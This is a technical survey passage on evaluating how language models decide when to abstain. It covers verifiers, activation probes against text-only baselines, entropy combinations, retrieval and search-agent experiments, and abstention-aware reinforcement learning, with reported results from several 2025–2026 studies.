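Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. One verifier approves 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, for a total of 630 + 90 = 720. Of these, 87.5% are right, so accuracy rises 17.5 points from the original 70%, at 72% coverage. A more lenient verifier approves 98% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Of the 926 answers it approves, 74.1% are right, a gain of only 4.1 points.

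A verifier's accuracy is a poor measure of its gain. If the first model is right 95% of the time, a verifier that approves every answer is also 95% accurate but provides no gain.

### Equal, larger and specialised verifiers

Lu and colleagues paired open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters as solvers and verifiers on nine sets of tasks. Gains were largest when the two models came from different families, smaller within a family, and smallest when a model checked its own answers. More accurate models were also more likely to approve wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family. For pairs from different families, gains were smaller when the two models' written solutions were more alike.

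Part of the reason may be that reasoning models already check their work, which leaves little for a second check by the same model to find. A search for phrases such as "let me check" found self-checking in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Verifiers helped most on logic puzzles and mathematics. Checking a completed Sudoku, for example, is much easier than solving one. But checking a recalled fact requires much the same knowledge as answering the question, so a larger verifier may succeed on factual questions simply because it knows more facts than the first model.

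This affects what a comparison can show:

| Verifier | What it adds | What the comparison tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar size, different family | A second opinion with partly different errors | Whether the mechanism does better than an ordinary second opinion |
| Larger model | Knowledge and reasoning ability that the first model lacks | Whether the mechanism is worth using when a stronger model is available |
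| Model trained to verify | Labels, and often a stronger model's judgements | Whether the mechanism does better than training a checker on the same data |

If only the larger verifier outperforms a mechanism, that mechanism may still be the best way to use the smaller model's knowledge. But a developer who can run the larger model should also use it to answer the questions. If the smaller model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and the larger one answers 900, using the larger model only as a verifier limits the system to 600 correct answers, even if it verifies perfectly.

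### When verification overtakes sampling

Comparisons between verifiers and majority voting often give both the same number of candidate solutions and ignore the cost of checking. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, count both with the formula

cost = S × (1 + λV)

where S is the number of solutions, V is the number of checks per solution, and λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. Their fine-tuned verifiers wrote checks up to twice as long as solutions, so they set λ to 2. One solution with 32 checks then costs 65 units, as much as 65 solutions without checks.

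The same model, or a fine-tuned copy of it, did the solving and the checking. With equal numbers of solutions, the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B verifier looked more efficient than voting, because it reached the same success rate with a quarter as many. With equal compute, voting was better until the budget became large:

| Model and test | Verifier | Compute to match voting's best | Gain over voting's best | Compute for that gain |
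| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | Fine-tuned | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | Fine-tuned | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | Fine-tuned | 16× | Nearly double | 256× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | Prompted | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | Prompted | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

MATH and AIME are sets of competition problems, and AIME's are harder. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, so more compute helped only if some of it went to checking. The verifier helped more on the hardest MATH problems, with relative improvements of up to 30%. But most of the gains are small for the size of the test. The MATH sample had 128 problems, so a 3.8% gain is about five problems at most.

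These multiples apply to choosing among answers, not to abstaining. A verifier that abstains can check a single answer once, which takes 1 + 2 = 3 units of compute when λ is 2. With the same budget, a sampling baseline can draw three answers and abstain when they disagree. Singhi and colleagues didn't compare these two methods, so the crossover for abstention could come much earlier or later than eightfold.

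The fine-tuned verifier needed up to 16 times less compute than a prompted one to reach the same success rate. But GPT-4o wrote the checks used for training, with access to the reference solutions, so the fine-tuned verifier had also learned from a stronger model. A mechanism that had neither GPT-4o's help nor the reference solutions would be at a disadvantage in a comparison with it.

### Three levels of classifier

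An abstention classifier is trained on labelled examples of the model's right and wrong answers. It can be as simple as logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. The main choice is what the classifier reads:

1. The question's text.
2. The question and the answer.
3. The model's internal activations, in which case the classifier is a probe.

The first classifier can learn which topics and kinds of question are difficult for the model, but it gives every answer to the same question the same score. A mechanism that beats only this baseline must be using more than the question's wording. It may still be relying on visible features of the answer, such as its length, hedging or format. A classifier that reads both the question and the answer can use those features without access to the model's internals.

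Beating the second classifier as well is better evidence that the mechanism uses information the text doesn't reveal. It isn't conclusive, because simple text classifiers miss a lot. A common version uses TF-IDF, which counts words and weights rare ones more heavily, so it can't determine whether a fluent sentence is true. A language model fine-tuned on the same labels is a much stronger classifier. If a probe still outperforms the mechanism, a developer with access to the activations and some labels doesn't need the more complex mechanism.

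*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a probe with four baselines built from the prompt and finds that the probe's advantage depends on what it predicts. For predicting whether an answer would be correct, the probe was 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the strongest baseline overall but 2.5 points less accurate on obscure questions. Both differences were within the variation between test folds. For predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up, the probe beat TF-IDF by 7.4 points, about four times that variation. This makes sense because refusal is the model's own behavior, while correctness also depends on facts the model may not represent.

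The best way to control for question difficulty is to compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this for a type of model that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly. A probe using the first 48 tokens of each answer scored the right answer higher in 71% of 237 pairs. A TF-IDF classifier using the same tokens did so in 76%. In 78% of the pairs, the conclusion came later in the right answer than in the wrong one, so much of what the probe detected may have been this difference in timing, which is visible in the text.

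### Answer length as a baseline

Length is the cheapest feature of an answer's text. *The Illusion of Progress* tests three versions: the length of one answer, the average length of ten sampled answers, and the spread of those ten lengths. Wrong answers tended to be longer and more variable. With a language model judging correctness and five examples in the prompt, the average AUROCs over three sets of questions were:

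| Score | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Eigenscore (agreement of activations across samples) | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Spread of lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |

Length is a competitive baseline for Eigenscore, which correlated with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. The paper's claim that length often matches or exceeds more sophisticated detectors is less convincing for semantic entropy. Across the six pairings of model and dataset, the best length score beat semantic entropy once, by 0.007, and tied with it once. The best length measure also differs between the two models, so choosing it after seeing the results would overstate how well length performs.

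The labels may also explain some of the length signal. Answers the judge marked "refuse" counted as errors, and a sentence explaining that the model doesn't know is longer than a two-word answer. A length score could therefore get credit for detecting these refusals, even though withholding them prevents no false statements. An evaluator can check this by removing refusals before comparing detectors.

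### What remains after a text-only control

Many tests of activation-based detectors use answers that the tested model didn't write. A dataset supplies a correct and a hallucinated answer, the model processes each one, and the detector classifies it from the model's activations. If the two kinds of answer differ in style, the detector can learn to recognize the style instead of the hallucination.

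Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested this explanation with 22 detectors on six corpora, running all 22 on Llama-3.3-70B and a few on eleven other models. Their text-only control, TXTEMB, measures the TF-IDF similarity between the hallucinated and reference answers. It can't be deployed because it needs the reference answer, but it shows how well the label can be predicted from wording alone. They flagged any detector whose AUROC was less than 0.05 above the control's.

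These are some of the results for Llama-3.3-70B. SAPLMA is a 2023 probe that reads one layer, DRIFT is the paper's own probe of changes between layers, and SelfCheckGPT looks for contradictions among ten samples:

| Corpus | Answers in the test | TXTEMB | SAPLMA | DRIFT | SelfCheckGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HaluEval | Supplied | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| Legal | Supplied | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
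| MedHallu | Supplied | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| TruthfulQA | Supplied | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| HaluBench | Freely generated | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| RAGTruth | Freely generated | not applicable | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

DRIFT scores 0.96 on HaluEval, below the control's 0.98. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu had the model write its own answers to the same corpus, DRIFT fell to 0.62. HaluBench gives the best evidence for probes. SAPLMA and DRIFT both beat the control by about 0.14 there, and both average about 0.88 across the twelve models, compared with 0.56 for SelfCheckGPT.

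RAGTruth contains answers based on supplied documents, with errors marked by human experts. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every detector scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Random guessing on a sample of 500 answers with this mix of labels would usually score between about 0.44 and 0.56, so the detectors' results are very close to chance.

The full results, however, contain two exceptions. One probe scored 0.39, and another, which reads how much activations vary across ten samples, scored 0.78. If the second figure is correct, the claim that all the detectors failed on RAGTruth is wrong. The results also contain other discrepancies, such as a DRIFT score on MedHallu that is 0.55 in one place and 0.89 in another. The case for a text-only control is still strong, but the individual scores need replication.

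### A shortcut inside RAGTruth

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found a shortcut besides the text in RAGTruth's mix of tasks. For Llama-2-7B, hallucinations appeared in 52% of answers to questions, 46% of document summaries and 86% of answers that turned structured data into prose.

A naive classifier that flags every data-to-text answer and nothing else had an AUROC of 0.712 on the whole dataset. ReDeEP, an elaborate detector that was then among the best on this dataset, scored 0.733 or 0.746 depending on the version, and SAPLMA scored 0.704. On the three tasks separately, the first version of ReDeEP scored only 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-text.

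The pooled score can be higher than all three because AUROC compares every hallucinated answer with every faithful one, including answers from different tasks. A detector that recognises the task gets many of those pairs right without detecting any errors. The data-to-text prompts are easy to recognise because they contain a distinctive data format, and a linear probe identified them perfectly. An evaluator can remove this shortcut by calculating AUROC within each task and averaging the results.

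Logistic regression on Llama-2-7B's activations scored between 0.64 and 0.69 within the three tasks and beat ReDeEP on all of them, but it didn't transfer to another dataset. When Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about passages, AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.55.

Those within-task scores are higher than most of the ones in *PARALLAX*, even though both studies used RAGTruth. One possible reason is that Hussain and Kantarcioglu were probably testing Llama-3.3-70B's activations on text from other systems, since RAGTruth's original answers and labels predate that model. A model's activations might contain some trace of its own guessing without showing when another model guessed.

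### Why simple probes can score 0.95 and still fail elsewhere

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) reported a much more favourable result in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*. They tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets with supplied answers. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights averaged an AUROC of 0.952, and none of twelve more complicated designs did better.

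They explain this with a simple piece of geometry. Let μ₁ be the average activation vector for hallucinated answers and μ₀ the average for factual ones. The mean shift is

δ = μ₁ − μ₀

Scoring each answer only by its position along δ gave an AUROC of 0.834, and removing δ from the activations lowered the AUROC to 0.499. Logistic regression did better than scoring by δ alone, mostly because it accounts for how the thousands of activation values vary together. If the classes differ mainly in their averages, a linear probe is enough, and a more complex probe can more easily fit noise.

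Length can't explain these results. It scored between 0.51 and 0.61 on the three datasets, and removing its influence changed the probe's AUROC by at most 0.003. But length is a weaker control than the full text. On two of the datasets, TruthfulQA and a dialogue version of HaluEval, a probe could pass the length control and still be learning how the dataset's creators phrase false answers. Some evidence against a purely stylistic explanation is that, in one model, pushing activations along δ made answers to TruthfulQA less truthful, and removing δ made them more truthful.

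In all three studies, a simple linear probe does about as well as much more elaborate detectors, so a new detector's extra complexity is hard to justify unless it beats one. Probes also transferred badly in all three. The DRIFT probe that Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on HaluBench scored 0.52 on RAGTruth. The mean-shift directions from Lee and colleagues' datasets were nearly perpendicular to each other. In a pilot with 817 examples, a probe trained and tested on supplied answers reached an AUROC of 0.943, but a direction learned from supplied answers reached only 0.477 on answers that the model wrote itself.

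This pilot shows that a probe's score of 0.95 on supplied answers is very weak evidence of how well the probe will work in deployment, where the model writes the answers. A probe trained on the model's own answers might still work, but the pilot didn't train one.

Researchers disagree about why transfer fails. Lee and colleagues suggest that different types of hallucination, such as lacking knowledge and exaggerating a source, have different internal signatures. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, similarly conclude that error detection generalises only between tasks that need similar skills. Dubanowska and colleagues suspect that detectors learn quirks of each dataset. They point out that transfer failed even between similar question-answering tasks, which the first explanation does not easily explain. A good test would hold the type of error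 fixed and change only the dataset and the writer of the answers. Under either explanation, a developer needs labelled examples from the intended use.

### Combining a probe with entropy

Probes and sampling filters make different mistakes, so a combination may do better than either. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested one of the simplest combinations in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. They trained a probe on the activations at the end of the question to predict whether the answer would be correct. A second logistic regression then combined the probe's estimate with an entropy-based score.

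The better detector varied by model. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than the probe for Llama-3.2-3B (0.884 versus 0.813), but the probe did better for Qwen3-4B (0.888 versus 0.844). Many of Qwen's answers, including some wrong ones, had zero entropy. The probe gave these answers varying scores and often rated the wrong ones as riskier.

Across four models and three datasets, the combination generally improved AUROC and the risk-coverage curve compared with entropy alone. Phillips and colleagues also measured how closely a system met a target error rate. They chose a threshold to meet the target on one set of questions, measured the actual error rate on another, and averaged the gap between the target and actual rates over targets from 5% to 30%. The combination usually reduced this gap too. The clearest exception was semantic entropy on MedicalQA, the hardest dataset, where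 adding the probe didn't reliably help.

The practical difference could be large when the target error rate is low. For Ministral-8B on biomedical questions, no entropy-based score achieved a 15% error rate without withholding nearly every answer, and adding the probe lowered the achievable error rate.

One reason for caution is that the probe reads activations from before the answer, so it may mostly be estimating the question's difficulty, and the main comparison is with entropy-based scores rather than a classifier of the question's text. The second regression was also trained on the same examples as the probe, where the probe's estimates look better than they would on new questions. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters. The paper's claim that the method needs just one pass through the model can't apply to semantic entropy, which requires several samples.

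Other evidence on combining signals is mixed. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that a probe and first-token entropy did equally well over all questions for a Qwen model, with AUROCs near 0.88, and that combining them added 0.07. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's combination of four detectors did worse than the best single detector on both TruthfulQA and RAGTruth. They report a gain of 0.041 on HaluBench, but only relative to DRIFT, one of the four. Another scored 0.97 alone, slightly above the combination's 0.96.

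The most likely explanation is that their four detectors all used the same activations, while a probe and sampled answers provide more distinct information. When an evaluator already has both scores, a regression on the two takes little extra work to include as a baseline. Any more sophisticated method of combining signals should have to outperform it.

### Making a trained baseline fair

The classifier should train on the same labelled answers as the mechanism. If the mechanism trains on 10,000 labelled answers and the classifier on 500, the comparison partly measures the effect of the extra data. For a mechanism that needs no labels, the evaluator can instead report how many labels the classifier needs to match it. That number may be small, since SAPLMA and DRIFT came close to their best performance on TruthfulQA with 250 labelled answers.

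The classifier also needs as much tuning as the mechanism. In a test by Lee and colleagues on instruction-tuned models, a stronger penalty on large weights raised the AUROC of logistic regression from 0.935 to 0.957. In their main test, AUROC averaged 0.918 using the last layer and 0.941 using the middle layer. A poor choice of penalty or layer can therefore lower the classifier's AUROC by about 0.02, which is enough to make a new detector look better than it is.

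Random splits can make both systems look better than they are. Lee and colleagues' version of TruthfulQA has 4,135 examples from a benchmark of 817 questions, or about five answers per question. They balanced the labels across the splits, but that alone doesn't keep all the answers to a question in the same split. A classifier trained on one answer and tested on another may recognise the question or repeated wording. The evaluator should therefore keep each question, and preferably each subject, within one split, so that a classifier can't score well by learning which subjects, such as chemistry, the model is bad at.

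The last requirement is a dataset that neither system saw in training or tuning. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) has a useful design for medical questions. It varies the specialty, the style of language and the source of the questions, and compares the probe with token entropy, agreement among samples, and the model's own yes-or-no judgement. The yes-or-no baseline uses the same prompt as the probe, so the comparison isolates what the activations add to the model's stated judgement.

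Detectors that need no training also have to pass this test if someone tuned their settings. Dubanowska and colleagues found that ReDeEP's AUROC on the Dolly dataset was 0.62 with settings tuned for Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned for RAGTruth.

The risk at the original abstention threshold is especially informative on a new dataset. A classifier may still rank the new answers well but score them all higher, so a threshold that allowed 10% errors on the old questions could allow far more on the new ones.

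## Retrieval and tool-using agents

Retrieval can correct a wrong date that sampling filters and probes can only withhold. A tool-using agent has even more freedom, because the model writes its own searches, reads the results, and then chooses whether to search again, open a page, run code or answer.

Unlike the earlier baselines, these change what information a system can use, so a gain over the plain model may come from new information rather than better judgement about when to answer. Suppose a developer gives a model a search tool, trains it to decline when the results are insufficient, and finds that errors fall by half. Comparing this system with the plain model can't show how much of the reduction came from the retrieved documents and how much from the training.

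### A two-by-two design

An evaluator can separate the two effects by running four systems on the same questions: with and without the mechanism, and with and without retrieval. The first two rows below repeat the earlier invented example of 1,000 questions, and the last two add retrieval:

| Mechanism | Retrieval | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Accuracy over all questions | Selective risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
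| Off | Off | 700 | 300 | 0 | 70% | 30% |
| On | Off | 540 | 60 | 400 | 54% | 10% |
| Off | On | 850 | 150 | 0 | 85% | 15% |
| On | On | 720 | 80 | 200 | 72% | 10% |

Risk falls from 30% in the first row to 10% in the last, and retrieval alone accounts for 15 of those 20 percentage points. Adding the mechanism to a system that already has retrieval removes the other 5 points but also withholds 130 answers that would have been right. A developer who compared only the first and last rows could not separate the two effects.

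The mechanism cuts risk by 20 points without retrieval but by only 5 with it, because retrieval leaves fewer errors to find. Relative to the error rate without the mechanism, it picks out errors slightly better with retrieval. Without retrieval, 240 of the 400 withheld answers (60%) would have been wrong, twice the plain model's error rate. With retrieval, 70 of the 200 withheld answers (35%) would have been wrong, 2.3 times the error rate of retrieval alone.

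Retrieval still reduces the mechanism's value to the developer. Without retrieval, the mechanism avoids 240 wrong answers and loses 160 right ones, so it is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 160/240, or 0.67 points. With retrieval, it avoids 70 wrong answers and loses 130 right ones, so the penalty must exceed 1.86 points.

Each retrieval condition also needs its own confidence-threshold baseline with the same coverage as the mechanism. The evaluator has to set the threshold separately for each condition because extra documents in the prompt can shift all the confidence scores. If the retrieval system with a threshold also answered 800 questions and got 84 wrong, its risk would be 10.5%, and the mechanism's own contribution would be half a percentage point.

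The design isolates judgement only if the two systems with retrieval have the same information. The simplest way to ensure this is to save the passages from one set of searches and give them to both systems. If each system searches for itself, the mechanism may change the queries and therefore the evidence retrieved. Changing the queries is a legitimate way to improve a product, but the comparison then tests the whole system, including how it searches.

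### What search does to abstention

More information doesn't always help models decide when to answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with and without a search tool on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The models ranged from two with 3 billion parameters to OpenAI's o4-mini and the large open models Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B. With the tool, each model could search a 2025 copy of Wikipedia up to ten times per question.

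The unanswerable questions come in three kinds. Some are about things nobody knows, such as the winner of the 2030 World Cup. Some rest on a false premise, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" Others leave out something essential, such as whether "the capital of Georgia" refers to the country or the US state. The researchers paired these questions with answerable ones of similar length and content, so that a model couldn't tell the two groups apart by topic.

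These are the average percentages of answerable questions that the models got right and of unanswerable questions on which they abstained. The last two columns leave out the small model Hermes3-3B:

| Kind of question | Right, no search | Right, search | Abstained, no search | Abstained, search | Abstained, no search, eight models | Abstained, search, eight models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
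| Answer unknown | 40.7 | 60.2 | 65.0 | 60.4 | 63.1 | 63.5 |
| False premise | 50.8 | 65.3 | 69.6 | 60.7 | 67.8 | 64.1 |
| Missing context | 73.8 | 80.6 | 27.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 23.2 |
| All | 55.5 | 68.8 | 54.7 | 47.7 | 52.7 | 50.2 |

Xie and colleagues report that search raised accuracy by 24.0% and lowered abstention by 12.8%. These are relative changes, equal to about 13 and 7 percentage points. (The individual models' figures imply a fall in abstention closer to 6 points.)

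Much of that fall comes from Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. Across the other eight models, abstention fell by an average of 2.5 points, and Kimi-K2 abstained slightly more often with search. For those eight models, abstention did not fall on questions about the unknown. It fell on questions with false premises or missing context, where a search can easily return pages that seem to fit the question. The accuracy gain depends much less on Hermes3-3B and is 12.6 points without it.

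The effect of search on the total number of questions handled correctly therefore depends on the mix of questions. Based on the nine-model averages, search lowers that total only if more than about 65% of the questions are unanswerable.

### Tokens per correct response

Search also costs more, and Xie and colleagues combine cost and correctness in a measure they call Tokens Per Correctness (TPC):

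TPC = total cost of all questions / number of correct responses

cost of a question = g + λx + μs

Here g is the number of tokens the model generates, x is the number of input tokens, including all retrieved text, and s is the number of searches. The researchers set λ to 0.25 and μ to 500. A response is correct if it gives the right answer to an answerable question or abstains on an unanswerable one. A lower TPC is better, and TPC is infinite if no response is correct.

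A response with 200 generated tokens, 2,000 input tokens (counted as 500) and one search (also counted as 500) has a total of 1,200. If every response has this total and 60% are correct, TPC is 1,200/0.6 = 2,000.

Xie and colleagues count each search as 500 output tokens, which looks far too low. They derive this weight from prices of $0.60 per million output tokens and $5 per thousand searches, but at those prices one search costs as much as about 8,300 output tokens. GPT-4o-mini's TPC rose from 176 without search to 828 with it, and the model averaged 0.83 searches on the questions it handled correctly. With a weight of 8,300, its TPC with search would be at least 7,300. This correction strengthens the finding that search is expensive, but it could change any ranking of systems that search at different rates.

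TPC also treats a wrong answer and an unnecessary abstention as equally bad, since both use resources without adding a correct response. It works as an efficiency measure alongside selective risk, but can't replace selective risk.

Six of the models also ran with other document collections. The table gives their averages, with a final row for a prompt that told them abstention was a valid response:

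| Condition | Answerable, right | Unanswerable, abstained | TPC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No search | 59.8% | 52.5% | 324 |
| Wikipedia, 2025 | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Wikipedia, 2018 | 71.1% | 47.9% | 900 |
| Web text without Wikipedia | 70.1% | 50.1% | 2,607 |
| Live web search | 72.3% | 46.5% | 902 |
| Wikipedia, 2025, with abstention prompt | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |

The noisy web text had little effect on accuracy or abstention but more than tripled the models' spending. Live web search gave the best accuracy but the worst abstention.

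A line in the prompt affects abstention more than any of the collections does. It adds 10 points, over four times what these models lost by searching Wikipedia, and lowers accuracy by 1.5 points. Worked examples of abstention added 13 points. A mechanism for search systems that gains 10 points over a search agent without that line is therefore no better than adding the line.

The results cover three of the four combinations of search and abstention prompt. No result tests the prompt without search, so it is unclear whether the prompt corrects a problem that search creates or one the models already had. The gains from prompting in AbstentionBench, where models had no search tool, suggest that much of the problem exists without search.

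The content of retrieved documents seems to influence whether a model abstains. A model judge sorted the documents for unanswerable questions into those that supported an answer and those that indicated there was none. The six models abstained 16–20% of the time when all of a question's documents supported an answer, and 89–99% of the time when all of them indicated there was none. Some of this gap may reflect the questions, since a well-known false premise is more likely to have a page debunking it. Adding ten synthetic documents indicating that no answer existed to each question's collection raised abstention by only 3.6 points. Xie and colleagues suggest that these documents ranked poorly in the search results or that the others outnumbered them.

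Longer searches brought little benefit. When the researchers varied o4-mini's search limit from 0 to 19, the share of all questions it handled correctly rose from 57.4% to 60.9% at a limit of three, then stayed flat or fell slightly. Abstention fell from 52.3% to 46.3% over the whole range. Deep research systems are an extreme case because they search at length before writing a report. Of three OpenAI systems, o4-mini-deep-research had the highest answer accuracy and the lowest abstention, with a TPC of about 38,900. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools, because one of the other two systems was GPT-4o-mini, a different model.

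### Removing the evidence

A more direct test of judgement is to ask a question that the documents can answer, then delete the supporting passages and ask it again. The system should now decline. Because the question hasn't changed, the system can't pass by recognising the style of trick questions. The evaluator also knows exactly what is missing.

*Rethinking Agentic RAG* (Zeng, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used this test on LogicalRAG, a search tool for agents. Most such tools rank passages by similarity in meaning to the query, so they return the nearest passages even if none is relevant. LogicalRAG lets the model write exact conditions with AND, OR, NOT and quoted phrases, and returns nothing if no passage meets them.

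The baseline, Agentic Hybrid, was a strong one. It used the same model, Qwen3.5-Plus, and the same procedure of up to eight rounds of searching, and differed only in its search tool, which combined keyword matching with similarity of meaning. Zeng and colleagues removed the supporting passages for 400 questions from each of three datasets whose questions require several linked facts:

| Dataset | System | Refused | Wrong answer | Right answer anyway |
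| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Hybrid | 0.913 | 0.050 | 0.038 |
| | LogicalRAG | 0.943 | 0.028 | 0.030 |
| HotpotQA | Hybrid | 0.660 | 0.160 | 0.180 |
| | LogicalRAG | 0.733 | 0.110 | 0.158 |
| MuSiQue | Hybrid | 0.728 | 0.175 | 0.098 |
| | LogicalRAG | 0.808 | 0.110 | 0.083 |
| Average | Hybrid | 0.767 | 0.128 | 0.105 |
| | LogicalRAG | 0.828 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

LogicalRAG refused more often and hallucinated less on all three. Zeng and colleagues think this is because several empty searches are better evidence that information is missing than a page of loosely related results.

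LogicalRAG's lower answer rate can explain most of its reduction in wrong answers relative to the hybrid system. LogicalRAG answered 17.2% of the questions, and the hybrid system answered 23.3%. If the hybrid system had declined additional questions at random until it matched LogicalRAG's answer rate, its rate of wrong answers would have fallen from 0.128 to about 0.095, roughly three-quarters of the way to LogicalRAG's 0.083. The remaining gap suggests that LogicalRAG was also somewhat better at choosing which questions to decline.

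A system that refuses everything gets a perfect score on this test, so it needs to be paired with a second test in which the passages are left in place. On a large collection with its evidence intact, LogicalRAG and the baseline were about equally accurate (71.7% and 71.6%). On smaller collections, LogicalRAG was 2.3 points worse (78.4% against 80.7%), with almost all of the loss on MuSiQue. Its extra caution may therefore have slightly reduced its accuracy.

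Some of the answers in the column of right answers may come from passages that the researchers didn't remove, but many probably come from the model's memory. Without any documents, the same model answered 51% of questions from these datasets correctly. Declining is the right response only if the system is supposed to answer from the documents alone, as a legal or medical assistant might be. Every system's prompt should state this requirement, because otherwise a baseline loses marks for answering correctly from memory.

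For *Calling the AI bluff*, a small test from September 2026, staff at the marketplace Earn Honest Dollar made 42 pairs of web pages that differed in one row. One page in each pair contained a requested detail, such as a price, and the other didn't, but both contained a decoy, such as an old price. When the detail was missing, 16 models invented it 70.7% of the time. An instruction not to guess cut this to 20.2%. The number of invented answers fell from 14 of 36 to 1 of 36 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 30 to 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

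Three paid extraction services that received the same instruction invented the detail in 7 of 31, 16 of 36 and 24 of 36 cases. A plain model with a careful prompt did better than most of these specialised services. Each system ran only once. The published rates also exclude pages where the detail was present, so they don't show whether the instruction made models miss it.

### Training a search agent to abstain

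Some developers build abstention into the agent's training. Search agents usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many questions and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, guessing never costs anything. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, propose abstention-aware reinforcement learning (AWA-RL), which also rewards declining, by an amount that depends on the question:

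reward for abstaining = 1 − max(p, 0.05)^γ

Here p is the agent's success rate on that question before this training, and γ, which the researchers call the courage factor, is set between 0 and 1. When γ is 0.2, abstaining earns a reward of 0.04 on a question the agent used to get right 80% of the time and 0.45 on one it almost never got right. A correction lowers the reward when the agent abstains more often than expected across a batch of questions and raises it when the agent abstains less often.

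The agent used Qwen2.5-7B and searched Wikipedia to answer questions from the same three datasets as LogicalRAG. It first learned from a larger model's examples, and then trained with one of these rewards:

| Reward for abstaining | Right, of all questions | Declined | Right, of questions answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
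| Fixed at 0.4 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.25 | 50.9% | 22.5% | 66.4% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.5 | 48.4% | 30.6% | 69.9% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 73.8% |

The main comparison is between the first and fourth rows. Precision, the share of the agent's answers that were right, rose by 10.3 points, while accuracy over all questions fell by 2.3 points. Per 1,000 questions, the agent gave about 157 fewer wrong answers and 23 fewer right ones, which is a good tradeoff for most uses.

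Much of the gain disappears when AWA-RL is compared with a fixed reward at the same coverage. Interpolating between the AWA-RL rows gives a precision of about 67% when the agent declines 23.9% of questions, which is 2 points higher than with a fixed reward of 0.2. When the agent declines 33.8%, the lead over a fixed reward of 0.4 is less than 1 point. AWA-RL's stability is a stronger argument for using it. When the agent trained without the larger model's examples, a fixed reward of only 0.05 made it decline 99.9% of the questions, while with AWA-RL and γ at 0.2 it still answered about three-quarters of them.

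The baselines in this comparison are all training methods. The comparison leaves out a prompt that allows abstention, a threshold on the original agent's confidence, and a filter on repeated runs like the one Mehta tested, which needs no training. Every system also had search, so the results can't show whether the agent learned to judge the retrieved evidence or to recognise the kinds of question it usually fails.

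### Errors that survive web search

With web search, models now make so few errors on short factual questions that an abstention or honesty mechanism has very little left to correct. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-5-thinking with web search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, whose answer key may be wrong about 3% of the time. Of the model's roughly 210 errors on the 4,326 questions, perhaps only 80 would be real.

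HalluHard is a harder benchmark, with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model generates two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the tested model must cite a source for its factual claims. A judge retrieves the full text of the sources and checks whether each reference exists and supports the claim. The hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail either test. For programming, it is the share of responses that contain an invented package, import or function.

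Fan and colleagues tested two leading models of the time with and without web search:

| Model | Search | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| | On | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | Off | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| | On | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |

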